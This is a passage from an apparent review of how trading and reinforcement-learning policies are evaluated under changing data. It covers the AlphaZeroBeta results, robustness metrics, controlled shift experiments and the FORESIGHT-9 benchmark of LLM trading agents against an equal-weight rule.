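Belyakov's policy, AlphaZeroBeta, buys and short-sells equal values of stock, so it has to profit from differences between companies and not from a rising market. Its reward is the return above the index divided by volatility, with penalties for correlation with the index and for trading. The table gives the mean Sharpe ratio over 22 test windows and nine seeds, with the reported standard deviation in brackets. The maximum-Sharpe portfolio uses weights that would have given the highest Sharpe ratio in past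 data.

| Index | AlphaZeroBeta | Buy and hold | Maximum-Sharpe portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Composite | 1.63 (0.38) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| FTSE 100 | 0.94 (0.19) | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| DAX | 0.86 (0.23) | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| S&P 500 | 1.61 (0.48) | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Hang Seng | 1.04 (0.33) | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Nasdaq-100 | 1.48 (0.41) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Dow Jones | 1.20 (0.28) | 0.58 | 0.76 |

AlphaZeroBeta had the highest mean in every market, and its correlation with the index stayed between −0.02 and 0.15. Without the correlation penalty, correlations rose to between 0.42 and 0.61, and the Sharpe ratio fell in all seven markets.

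The size of the lead is less certain. The bracketed figures look too small to describe half-year results, as explained earlier. A Sharpe ratio measured over eleven years has a standard error of about 0.30, so the difference between the ratios of two uncorrelated strategies has a standard error of about 0.43. AlphaZeroBeta's lead over the better benchmark ranges from 0.35 on the DAX to 0.83 in Shanghai, and none of the seven leads exceeds two standard errors. It is more persuasive that all seven are positive, though the markets are related. Shanghai has the largest lead, but it is also the market where the fixed list of companies probably inflates the results.

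Trading costs are another concern. AlphaZeroBeta trades an average of 56% of the fund's value every day. For S&P 500 shares, Belyakov assumes costs of 0.05% to 0.15% of each trade, which comes to 0.028% to 0.084% of the fund's value per day. The return that common risk factors do not explain is 0.042% per day after costs. If true costs were 50% higher, between a third and all of that return would disappear.

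The maximum-Sharpe benchmark also trades every day, turning over 47% of its value. Monthly adjustments would probably have cut its costs considerably and made it a stronger benchmark. Kashif and Ślepaczuk adjusted their minimum-variance benchmark monthly, and it traded on average only about 0.2% of its value per day.

Regression on common risk factors shows that AlphaZeroBeta partly follows trends, as it tends to buy shares that have recently risen and sell those that have fallen. This explains some of its profit, but a significant positive return remained in all six markets that Belyakov analysed.

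AlphaZeroBeta's advantage on drawdown is unreliable because the reported figures conflict. Belyakov gives a largest drawdown of 75% for buying and holding the Nasdaq-100 between 2014 and 2024, while Kashif and Ślepaczuk give 35% for a fund that tracks the same index over a longer period that includes those years. The two studies must be calculating drawdown differently, or one of the figures is wrong.

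### Common findings and obstacles to comparison

All three rolling evaluations show that learned policies can change the kind of risk a trader takes, and that this effect carries over to new data. Zernikov's policy had lower downside variance in all nine years. In each of Kashif and Ślepaczuk's markets, the learned design with the best Sharpe ratio could hold cash. AlphaZeroBeta stayed nearly uncorrelated with every index. Evidence of higher returns is less consistent. Kashif and Ślepaczuk found no significant increase, and the increase Belyakov found depends on assumptions about costs.

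Simple rules also explain part of what the networks do in all three cases. Short formulas matched or beat Zernikov's networks on most measures, equal weights matched or beat most of Kashif and Ślepaczuk's designs, and trend following accounts for some of AlphaZeroBeta's profit. A benchmark that isolates what a policy has learned is therefore more informative than the most familiar benchmark.

The size of the gains is much harder to compare, because the procedures differ in almost every respect.

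| | Zernikov | Kashif and Ślepaczuk | Belyakov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training window | Expanding | Rolling, 5 years | Rolling, 3 years |
| Retraining | Every year | Yearly, if the rule requires it | Every six months |
| Test record | 9 years | 16 periods of one year | 22 half-years |
| Trading costs | None | 0.02% | 0.05% to 0.30%, plus fees for short selling |
| Main benchmark | Black-Scholes hedge | Index fund | Index and optimised portfolios |

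The Nasdaq-100 is the only market that appears in both portfolio studies. Kashif and Ślepaczuk's policies had Sharpe ratios of 0.86 to 0.88 there, below buy-and-hold, while Belyakov's AlphaZeroBeta reached 1.48, well above it. AlphaZeroBeta retrains more often, but it can also sell shares short and uses company accounts and news as inputs. The test years also differ, and only Belyakov subtracts the interest rate on cash before calculating the Sharpe ratio. An operator therefore cannot use the gap to decide whether to retrain twice a year. That decision would require running the same policy with several retraining intervals on the same dates, as Williams and colleagues did for hospital admissions.

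## From a past record to a claim of robustness

A retraining procedure with a good record in a rolling evaluation invites the claim that it is robust, meaning that it will keep working when conditions change. The claim needs more support than the record alone can give. The full argument is:

1. The record contains real changes in the data-generating process.
2. The test copied the way the operator will use the procedure.
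3. Nobody chose the procedure by looking at its results on the same record.
4. Future changes will resemble past ones.
5. Therefore the procedure is robust to change.

If any of the first four statements is false, the record may still describe the past correctly, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

### Counting changes instead of days

If the data did not change while a procedure was being tested, the results do not show that it can handle change. This may be true of Kan and colleagues' ten-week test of a PDF detector.

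A record of several thousand daily outcomes may contain only two or three breaks, and for a claim about what happens at a break, those two or three are the sample. Suppose that breaks are independent draws from one population and that the procedure fails at each with probability q. It then survives n breaks in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is compatible with n survivals at 95% confidence:

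q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a procedure has survived every break so far and breaks are treated as independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failing at a break is 63% after three breaks, so it could still fail at more than half of future breaks. The bound is 26% after ten breaks and falls below 5% only after 59. More days within the same regimes give a better measurement of how the procedure did in each one, but they do not change these bounds.

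The number of regime changes in a record is often uncertain. The crash and recovery of 2020 could count as one change, two, or none, if the process was stationary all along. An analyst who draws the boundaries after seeing the policy's profits can also make the record look better than it is, so it is safer to date the regimes from market data or outside events.

*FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI trading agents, applies the same principle to simulated markets. It compares each agent with a simple baseline over 245 ten-day windows in each of nine scenarios, or 2,205 comparisons per agent. But it calculates its intervals by resampling the nine scenarios rather than individual windows, because windows from the same scenario share market conditions.

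### The test and the choice of procedure

The second premise fails if the operator retrains on a different schedule in use, if outcomes arrive later than they did in the test, or if the policy's own trades move the prices that a replay holds fixed. It can also fail because of the software that runs the policy. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) calls this a policy-implementation shift. For example, an operator might store a network's numbers with fewer digits to make it run faster, and the rounding can change which actions the policy takes.

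A policy can do well for reasons other than retraining. In one of Luo and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that searches for trading signals gained 86.3% even though its library of signals had emptied and its holdings had moved towards equal amounts of every asset. In the same scenario, a fixed rule that restored equal amounts every ten trading days gained 93.2%. Running a version that never retrains, as Williams and colleagues did at the Perth hospital, helps separate the benefit of retraining from the effect of favourable conditions.

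Selection undermines the third premise, especially when the record contains few breaks. If a researcher revises a procedure because it failed in 2020, the only crisis in the record, no unused crisis remains to test it on. With three breaks, one revision after each failure may be enough to produce a procedure that passes all of them.

### Whether the next change will resemble past ones

A past record cannot establish the fourth premise, because it does not include the next change in the data. Zernikov's hedging policies, for example, first earned a significantly lower reward than Black-Scholes in 2022, the eighth test year.

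An operator can make the premise more precise by stating which part of the process may change, by how much and how fast, as Schneider and colleagues do with the limit ρ in their bound. The operator can also check whether results at earlier breaks predicted the result at the next one, although a record with three breaks allows only two such checks.

Run and Ding recommend testing policies on changes that vary in frequency and in how easily the policy can observe them. Frequency matters because a procedure that copes with one change a year may never recover if changes come every month.

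### Three properties called robustness

"Robust" can mean a small loss when the data change, fast recovery after retraining, or a stable advantage over a rival. A procedure can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose procedures A and B both score 10 per period before a break and would have kept scoring 10 without it. Over the ten periods after the break, A scores 0 in the first two and 10 in the other eight, while B scores 8 throughout. A rival procedure scores 7 in every period.

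| Measure over the ten periods | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8 | 8 |
| Immediate drop | 10 | 2 |
| Time below the old level | 2 periods | All 10 periods |
| Average lead over the rival | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest lead over the rival | −7 | 1 |

B has the smaller initial loss and the more stable advantage, while A recovers faster. If breaks with the same effect arrive every n periods, A averages 10(n − 2)/n and B averages 8. A is therefore better on average only if regimes last more than ten periods. A averages 5 when regimes last four periods and 9.5 when they last 40.

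The immediate drop is the last score before the change minus the first score after it, before the procedure has learned from any new data. Recovery time is the time until the score returns to a target, such as its previous level. The area under the performance curve adds up the scores over time. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, compare this area with the same method's area in a run without any change:

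drop ratio = 1 − (area with the change)/(area without it).

For both A and B, the drop ratio is 1 − 80/100 = 0.2. Despite its name, the ratio measures accumulated damage, so it cannot distinguish a deep, short fall from a shallow, long one.

The drop ratio also requires a run without the change, which a simulator can provide but a historical record cannot. Recovery time has a related problem in real markets, because if hedging becomes harder for everyone, even the best possible policy may never return to its old score. Comparing the policy with a rival on the same dates removes part of this problem, and reporting its lead separately for each regime shows whether that lead is stable.

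Wang and colleagues' results include a case where the measures conflict. They tested AES, a method that makes a policy act more randomly when its prediction errors rise. They added it to four existing learning algorithms and ran these on 12 tasks, most of them involving simulated robots. During training they changed the goals or the physics suddenly, steadily, periodically or in a mixture of these.

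After sudden changes, AES shortened recovery in every task and for every algorithm. Average recovery time fell from 14.0% to 7.7% of all training steps for SAC and from 12.1% to 8.4% for PPO, both standard algorithms. But on the five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, PPO's drop ratio after sudden changes worsened from 0.25 to 0.27. This happened only because AES improved PPO's area more without the changes, from 0.88 to 0.94, than with them, from 0.66 to 0.69.

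### Changing one component at a time

A historical break usually alters many things at once, and nobody can rerun it. In an experiment, researchers can create the change themselves, so they know its date and cause and can repeat it.

Wibowo and colleagues trained policies to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, seeing only the cells around them. They compared three algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action from stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly using recent episodes. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one component and let training continue for another 150. They made five changes, each in separate runs:

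- Starting position: the policy starts on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom.
- Transitions: the obstacles, previously fixed, move one cell at every step.
- Rewards: the reward for reaching the target and the penalty for hitting an obstacle shrink from 10 to 1, while the cost of a move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1.
- Observations: the policy's view shifts by one cell along both axes.
- Implementation: the program rounds the network's outputs before choosing an action.

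The table gives average success rates over five runs. The first row covers the 50 episodes before the change, and the others cover the 150 episodes after it.

| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Starting position | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Transitions | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Rewards | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Observations | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
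| Implementation | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

DQN did best when the obstacles began to move and worst when the view shifted, while PPO did the opposite. An experiment with only one of these changes could therefore have favoured either algorithm. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since results varied considerably between the five runs. The researchers tried only one size of each change, so the table does not show which component matters most.

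PPO's success rate rose slightly after its view shifted, from 0.73 to 0.76, but PPO was still learning, and it did worse than in a run without the shift. Comparing scores before and after a change can miss such damage, so experiments need a control run.

Some of the measures are less informative than they look. The success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 0.02. The reported immediate effects, which range from −0.020 to 0.004, would therefore be small however much the change affected performance. DQN's −0.020 for the new starting position is the largest fall possible, so all five runs must have failed in the first episode after the change.

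The recovery target was a success rate of 0.90 for every algorithm. DQN had been above that level before the change, but PPO had to do much better than before to count as recovered.

Wibowo and colleagues also combine average performance, final performance and recovery into one score. After the rounding change, PPO scores 0.78 and DQN 0.76. DQN succeeded more often over the 150 episodes, but PPO finished with a higher success rate and recovered sooner. An operator for whom every failure matters might still prefer DQN, so the separate measures are more useful than the combined score.

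Published results contain similar reversals. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark called RL-ViGen, in which policies control a simulated robot hand from camera images. Two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, succeeded roughly 86% and 89% of the time in training. When the colours of the scene changed strongly, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. When the camera moved a long way, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%. In an illustrative selection of eleven other studies of robustness or adaptation, none had tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy's implementation.

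### Hedging policies in a market built to drift

Schneider and colleagues did a similar experiment with hedging policies in the Heston model. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which makes the training data harder. One version gives more weight to the market paths where the policy loses most. Another alters the paths in directions that increase the loss, and a third does both.

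In the stationary market, the training and test paths came from the same process. The drifting market had eight consecutive blocks of 4,000 paths. From the first block to the last, long-run volatility rose from 20% to 40% and the stock's average growth rate from 0 to 20%. The researchers trained the policies on blocks 1 to 5, chose settings on block 6, and tested on blocks 7 and 8. The table gives the average loss in the worst 5% of paths, over five seeds.

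| Training method | Stationary market | Drifting, block 7 | Drifting, block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.63 | 7.95 | 8.99 |
| More weight on bad paths | 3.63 | 7.24 | 8.13 |
| Altered paths | 3.54 | 7.05 | 7.81 |
| Both | 3.54 | 6.64 | 7.27 |

In the stationary market, the best adversarial training reduced tail losses by only 2.4%. In the drifting market, the combined version reduced them by 12.6% in block 6, 16.5% in block 7 and 19.2% in block 8, so its advantage grew as conditions moved away from the training data. Testing only in a stationary market would have missed most of this benefit.

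The policies were not retrained after block 5, so the experiment measures resistance to change, not recovery from it. Every method's losses increased from block 7 to block 8, but any hedger would have seen some of that increase, because a more volatile market is harder to hedge. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the size of each method's increase.

The gains also depended on trading costs. With a cost of 0.5% of each trade, the combined version's advantage in block 8 shrank to 6.6%. Altering the paths alone had reduced tail losses in that block by 13.1% without costs, but with costs it gave worse results than ordinary training. Choosing this version from a test without costs would therefore have made the hedge worse.

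In another experiment, Schneider and colleagues used market models fitted to the share prices of five large American companies. They trained on paths from models fitted to 2008–2019 prices, chose settings on models fitted to 2020–2023 prices and tested on models fitted to 2024–2025 prices. With five shares and two ways of generating the training paths, they had ten comparisons.

The combined version had lower test risk than ordinary training in six of the ten comparisons and slightly higher risk in one. In the other three, the results on the 2020–2023 models favoured ordinary training, so the combined version was the same as ordinary training. All the paths were simulated, although the models came from real prices. The ten comparisons cover the same three periods, so they provide much less evidence about market changes than ten independent comparisons would.

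### Who chooses the changes

The main objection to such experiments is that a designer who chooses the changes also influences which method will look robust. In the drifting market, volatility rose steadily through all eight blocks, so block 6, which was used to choose the settings, had already moved toward the conditions in the test blocks. The altered training paths mainly had larger price swings, which rising volatility also produces. This design was unlikely to reveal a weakness that appears when volatility falls or jumps suddenly.

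The models fitted to real prices provide a partial check. For all five companies, volatility was lower in 2024–2025 than in 2020–2023, and the gains from adversarial training were less consistent. But the option and the measure of risk also differed, so the direction of the change in volatility may not be the reason.

The problem of choice also applies to a historical record, which contains only the few changes that happened to occur. Most researchers already know what those changes were. If researchers create the change themselves, the first premise is guaranteed to be true, and they can include a control run and repeat the experiment many times. But the evidence then covers only the kinds and sizes of change they tested.

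The designer has less influence if someone other than the method's developer chooses the changes to test before seeing any results. The experimenter can also increase a change until the procedure fails or loses its advantage. This can support a specific claim, such as "keeps its advantage until volatility doubles", which an operator can compare with conditions in a real market, unlike a general claim of robustness to changing data. Wibowo and colleagues similarly recommend that every claim name the components and changes tested.

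### Rankings in nine simulated futures

Operators often use past results to choose between procedures, which requires only that the ranking carry over to new conditions. FORESIGHT-9, published in August 2026, tests whether the ranking does carry over for AI trading agents. Its future scenarios, all simulated, share the real market data up to 16 July 2026, then diverge and run to the end of 2035.

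A team of AI agents wrote the nine scenarios, each centred on a crisis such as a sovereign debt crisis, a nuclear escalation or a pandemic. Every scenario has four or five stages with target values for share indices, commodities, cryptocurrencies and bond yields. A program fills in the daily path between targets by adding random variation that disappears at the end of each stage, so that prices reach the targets exactly. The agents receive only the data up to the current simulated date. Because the events are invented, they cannot have appeared in the training data of the language models behind the agents.

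Luo and colleagues tested two agent designs, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter, each with two language models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both designs search for trading signals and choose a new portfolio every ten trading days. The researchers ran each of the four combinations once in each scenario, for 36 runs in total.

To get a ranking from past data, the researchers froze each agent's policy as of 15 July 2026 and replayed it on market data from July 2020 onwards. The table compares this ranking with the scenario results. The equal-weight rule restores equal holdings of all 15 assets every ten trading days.

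| Agent | Yearly return in the replay | Rank in the replay | Median rank in the scenarios | Scenarios ahead of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner, DeepSeek | 21.6% | 1 | 4 | 0 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, GPT | 18.8% | 2 | 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FactorMiner, GPT | 17.2% | 3 | 1 | 4 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, DeepSeek | 16.1% | 4 | 2 | 1 of 9 |

The agent that ranked first in the replay came first in only one scenario. Luo and colleagues measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. For n agents whose two ranks differ by dᵢ, it is

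1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation between the replay ranks and the median ranks in the table is 1 − 6 × 18/60 = −0.8. When calculated separately for each scenario, it ranges from −1 to 0.8, with a median of −0.8 and a mean of −0.42. Across the scenarios, only 17 of 54 pairs of agents kept their order, whereas 27 would be expected if the rankings were unrelated.

This is weak evidence that past winners tend to become losers. With four agents, a random ranking would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six. When Luo and colleagues ranked the agents by Sharpe ratio instead of return, the mean correlation was about zero and half of the pairs kept their order, as one would expect by chance. Under either measure, the replay did not help choose an agent for the scenarios.

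The replay also differs greatly from a rolling evaluation because it tested each policy on the data the agent had learned it from and kept the policy frozen, whereas the agents continued to adapt in the scenarios. It therefore violates the second and third premises. This may be why the rankings failed to carry over, but chance variation in the agents' results or differences between the simulated and real markets could also explain it. A fairer test would start the agents in 2020 and give them only the data available at each date, although their language models may already have been trained on later events.

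The equal-weight rule beat the agents in 31 of the 36 runs, with an average gain of 70.2% over the nine and a half years. FactorMiner with DeepSeek was the only agent that beat this rule in the replay, by about 2.5 percentage points a year, but it trailed the rule in all nine scenarios. However, the rule's success may partly reflect how the program builds prices. Luo and colleagues caution that repeatedly steering prices towards fixed targets may favour a rule that keeps restoring equal holdings. Buying equal amounts at the start and never trading again gained only 22.0%.
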